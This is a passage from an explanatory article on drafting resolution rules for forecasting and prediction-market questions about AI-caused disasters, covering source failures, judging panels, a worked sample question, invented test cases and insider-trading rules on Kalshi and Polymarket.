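The rules of a similar contract, Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 21?*, would have made such an error permanent. Under them, a key intersection counted as captured if any part of it was red on the map by the deadline, even if Russia later lost control of it. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* now explains that one note on the map shows when edits are under way and another shows when the day's version is final, so a contract should specify the final version.

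A question about cause should likewise count only the final report, not preliminary reports, urgent recommendations or press releases. It should also require the report to fault the AI system itself, which the Tempe finding did not do.

### When the source changes or stays silent

The writer needs a rule for each way in which a source can fail.

| What happens | Rule to write in advance |
|---|---|
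| The body gets a new name | The same body counts under any name |
| It loses the power to rule | Whoever takes over the power counts; if nobody does, the fallback applies |
| It splits, or two bodies publish rulings | Rank the sources, or send any conflict to the fallback |
| It revises a ruling | The version in force at the resolution deadline counts |
| It stays silent | The fallback begins the day after the deadline |

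Exchanges already use some of these rules. One Kalshi contract on golf ranks its sources, starting with the tournament's governing body, followed by ESPN, and excludes revisions made after it expires. Another lets Kalshi add a source through a formal amendment.

Polymarket's *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by November 30?* names a second map to use if the first becomes unavailable. That fallback would not have helped on November 15, when the first map was available but wrong. A fallback should also apply when a source disowns what it published.

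### How a panel of judges works

On Metaculus, a resolution council is a person or group named in the resolution criteria with authority to decide the answer. If the council is one person, there may be no second opinion. Metaculus uses councils for questions it thinks could be among the site's top 1% for impact. The council chooses the resolution that best fits the question and its criteria, and Metaculus can replace a member who is unavailable.

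The council proposed in *AI safety forecasting questions* has the broader job of making a subjective judgment where no source would settle the matter. One question is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. The council would estimate the figure, partly because China probably won't disclose it. A government that withholds a disaster report creates much the same problem.

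An earlier project, the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, offered its services to any forecasting platform and promised to say within a week whether it could take a request. Its organisers planned to start with at least five AI researchers from different organisations. Members would publicly pledge to vote by a set date, and a majority would decide without having to give reasons.

A proposal in Metaculus' *Self-resolving question methods* requires more agreement. The question would resolve No if the community's forecast settled at 2% or below, and Yes if it settled at 98% or above. Otherwise three people would decide, and the question would resolve Ambiguous unless they were unanimous.

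The voting rule makes a large difference. In the table, each judge independently has an 80% chance of reaching the right answer, which is an illustrative figure.

| Panel | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges, majority | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Three judges, unanimous | 51% | 1% | 48% |
| Five judges, majority | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Five judges, four votes needed | 74% | 1% | 26% |

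A panel of five judges that needs four votes gives wrong answers as rarely as a panel of three that must be unanimous, and it leaves about half as many questions unanswered. Real judges would make more mistakes than the table shows, because they would read the same news reports and could all be misled by them.

### A panel compared with an official body

A panel can rule on any kind of disaster, including a blackout, a bank failure or a military strike, while most official bodies cover only one kind. It answers the exact question forecasters were asked, and can do so by a fixed date. It also doesn't have to protect a disaster budget or please voters.

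A panel's greatest weakness is that it can't compel anyone to hand over evidence, so it has to rely on what investigators, journalists and leakers make public. Its members may also have conflicts of interest, as one member of the Cyber Safety Review Board did. Volunteers might hesitate to blame a large company for 100 deaths if they feared a lawsuit. Forecasters also have to predict the opinions of a few people, some of whom may leave the panel before the question resolves.

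The question should therefore resolve on an official finding if there is one, and go to the panel only if there isn't. The panel can't include the question's author or other members of the Metaculus community, because the site doesn't let questions give them resolution authority. Once the site has agreed to the judges, each could rule separately on a few old cases, such as the Uber crash in Tempe. If they disagree about a case whose facts are well known, the criteria need more work before launch.

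### A complete question

This version is for a site that scores forecasts without trading.

> **Will an AI system cause an event that kills at least 100 people in 2027 or 2028?**
>
> This question resolves Yes if a single event that begins between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2028 kills at least 100 people, and a competent investigator publishes a finding by June 30, 2030 that an AI system caused the deaths. If investigators leave an event unsettled, a panel may rule on it by September 30, 2030. If no event qualifies, the question resolves No. Forecasting closes on December 31, 2028. All dates are in UTC.
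>
> **Fine print**
>
> 1. An AI system is software that uses machine learning to produce predictions, decisions or content. Military systems and deliberate misuse count.
> 2. The deaths must follow from one failure, attack, release or decision. Deaths from separate incidents involving the same product are not added together. An event begins on the day of the first death.
> 3. The death toll is the latest figure, as of June 30, 2030, from the government body that records deaths where the event happened. If that body gives no figure, the latest one from a United Nations agency applies. If neither exists, the panel estimates the toll. If a source gives a range, the midpoint applies.
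> 4. A competent investigator is a public authority, court or official inquiry with legal power to investigate the event, under whatever name it has at the time. Organisations that built, sold or operated the system do not count, nor do evaluators that depend on such organisations for access.
> 5. The finding must appear in a final published report or judgment. It must name an action, output, failure or design flaw of the AI system as a cause of the deaths. It may name other causes, and it need not rank them or explain why the system behaved as it did. If the document lists contributing factors separately from causes, a system listed only as a contributing factor does not count.
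> 6. If a final report on the causes of an event does not name an AI system as a cause, that event does not qualify. A report that leaves the cause undetermined does not settle the event.
> 7. The question resolves Yes as soon as a qualifying finding appears. If the investigator withdraws or changes the finding by June 30, 2030, the platform corrects the resolution. Later changes have no effect. If investigators disagree, the panel decides.
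> 8. The panel also considers any event that no investigator has settled by June 30, 2030, if at least two major news organisations have independently reported evidence that an AI system helped cause it.
> 9. The platform names five panel members and two alternates before forecasting opens. They may not forecast on this question, or work for, advise or own shares in an AI developer. They decide whether the deaths would probably have been avoided without the system's action, output, failure or design flaw. A Yes or No needs four votes. If the panel cannot reach four votes on an event, and no other event qualifies, the question resolves Ambiguous. The panel publishes its reasons.

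Clause 4 excludes evaluators whose reports the company can redact, such as METR at Anthropic, but the panel can still use those reports as evidence. Clause 7 relies on a practice Metaculus already allows, in which a question can resolve on early results and re-resolve if the final ones differ. Re-resolving would be harder for an exchange, which would have to recover money from traders.

The panel's test is looser than the investigator's. A system that an accident board would list only as a contributing factor might pass a but-for test, so withholding a report could make a Yes resolution more likely, although the four-vote rule partly offsets this.

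The question would also be a poor fit for a real-money exchange because it counts deliberate misuse, so a trader could profit from an attack. Kalshi doesn't list markets on war, assassination or violence, and Metaculus only accepts questions that could encourage harmful acts if the public interest is clear.

### Three invented cases

Suppose that in May 2027, an AI system that directs trains sends a passenger train onto an occupied track in Illinois. The state records 128 deaths. In September 2028, the NTSB finds that the probable cause was the system's failure to detect a stationary train, and the question resolves Yes that month.

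In October 2028, an AI tool for air traffic controllers assigns two airliners over Texas the same altitude. A controller approves the instruction without checking it, and a badly maintained collision alert fails. The crash kills 212 people. In March 2030, the NTSB names the tool's instruction, the controller's approval and the airline's maintenance as the probable cause, without ranking them. The question resolves Yes because clause 5 requires only that the system be one of the causes. If the Board had listed the tool only as a contributing factor, the crash would not have qualified. Some forecasters would object to this rule, but they could have read it before forecasting.

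In December 2028, a faulty update to an AI system that sets drug doses kills patients in another country's public hospitals over one weekend. The health ministry first reports 94 deaths and raises the figure to 117 a year later. A judge investigates, but the government refuses to publish the report while families are suing. By June 2030, two newspapers have independently obtained hospital logs that show the system ordering fatal doses. The panel votes four to one that the system caused the deaths, and the question resolves Yes. Without the logs, the case might not have reached the panel. If it had reached the panel on weaker evidence, the members would probably have split and the question would have resolved Ambiguous.

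The hospital case also shows a weakness in clause 3, which relies on a death toll from the same government that withheld the report. If the ministry had kept its figure at 94, the question would have resolved No even if every panel member thought the true number was higher. Letting the panel overrule official tolls would fix this, but it would also give the panel more discretion in every other case.

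Now suppose the question had relied on a single designation: "Will the NTSB find by June 30, 2030 that an AI system was the probable cause of an accident in 2027 or 2028 that killed at least 100 people?" The train crash would still have resolved it Yes, and the question would have needed far fewer conditions. The midair collision would have caused a dispute over whether one of three causes is "the" probable cause. The hospital deaths would not have counted, because the NTSB has no role in hospitals or in most accidents abroad. If they had been the only disaster of the period, the official record would have shown no AI catastrophe in those two years.

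### Failures to look for before publishing

A writer can find most drafting mistakes by inventing a few disasters like these and asking people who did not help write the question to resolve it for each one.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The title and criteria describe different events | Readers change their forecasts sharply after reading the criteria |
| The source has no authority over the event | Nobody can name the law, or a past case, that would let it rule |
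| The deadline is too early | The body's usual lag is longer than the gap between the event window and the deadline |
| A key word is ambiguous | Two careful readers resolve the same invented case differently |
| Nothing can produce a No | The writer can describe evidence for a Yes, but not what would settle a No |
| A provisional version could count | The source posts drafts, live updates or preliminary reports |
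| The fallback won't start | It applies only if the source disappears, and not if the source is silent or wrong |
| The question rewards harm | Someone could bring about a Yes by committing a crime |
| Insiders can profit | Some people will know the ruling before the public does, and no rule bars them from trading |

### Trading by people inside the source

NTSB staff see a proposed finding before the public does, and WHO officials may know that a declaration is coming. Kalshi bans employees of a contract's source agency from trading it, along with anyone who has important non-public information about the contract or can influence its outcome. Its list of source agencies includes FEMA, the WHO for mpox and bird flu, the Bureau of Economic Analysis for recessions, and OpenAI for contracts on GPT-5.

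Kalshi has enforced the ban on trading by source agency staff. According to its *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2026), it suspended a trader for two years for betting on contracts about the YouTube creator MrBeast while working for or affiliated with the contracts' source agency. He had to give up $5,397.58 in profits and pay a further $15,000. He was an editor for the channel, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026).

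Government employees can be insiders too. A federally employed teleprompter operator appears to have made about $90,000 from suspicious trades on the president's speeches, according to Law360's *Kalshi Says Gov't Employee Traded On Trump Speeches*.

The economist Robin Hanson, a pioneer of prediction markets, thinks insiders should be allowed to trade because markets exist to inform decisions (Hong, 2026, *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*). An insider's trades can make a price more accurate. But people need warning of an AI catastrophe years ahead, and an official who trades the day before a report comes out adds almost nothing to that warning.

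Hanson's argument is weaker still when the insider can change the ruling, as someone apparently did with the map of Myrnohrad. An investigator who had bet on Yes could push to reclassify an AI system from a contributing factor to a cause, and outsiders would struggle to tell the change from honest judgment. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026) reports that in March Polymarket made clear that users may not bet if they could influence the outcome.

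In June 2026, Kalshi introduced a risk score for new markets. The score rises when the outcome depends on one person or on an opaque group with broad discretion. By that standard, a market on a WHO emergency or a major disaster declaration is riskier than one on a GDP figure. Traders in high-risk markets must now state where they work, but Quartz (2026), citing NBC News, reports that Kalshi doesn't plan to check their answers routinely.

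A ban on trading by the source's own staff also does not cover many of the people who know most, such as the outside specialists who help the NTSB and advise the WHO. After an AI disaster, the developer's engineers might know before any investigator which model had failed. Kalshi's general ban on trading with inside information would cover all of these people, but it is harder to enforce because the exchange has to show what a trader knew. A question's rules should therefore explicitly bar these groups, along with the panel and anyone who has seen a draft report.
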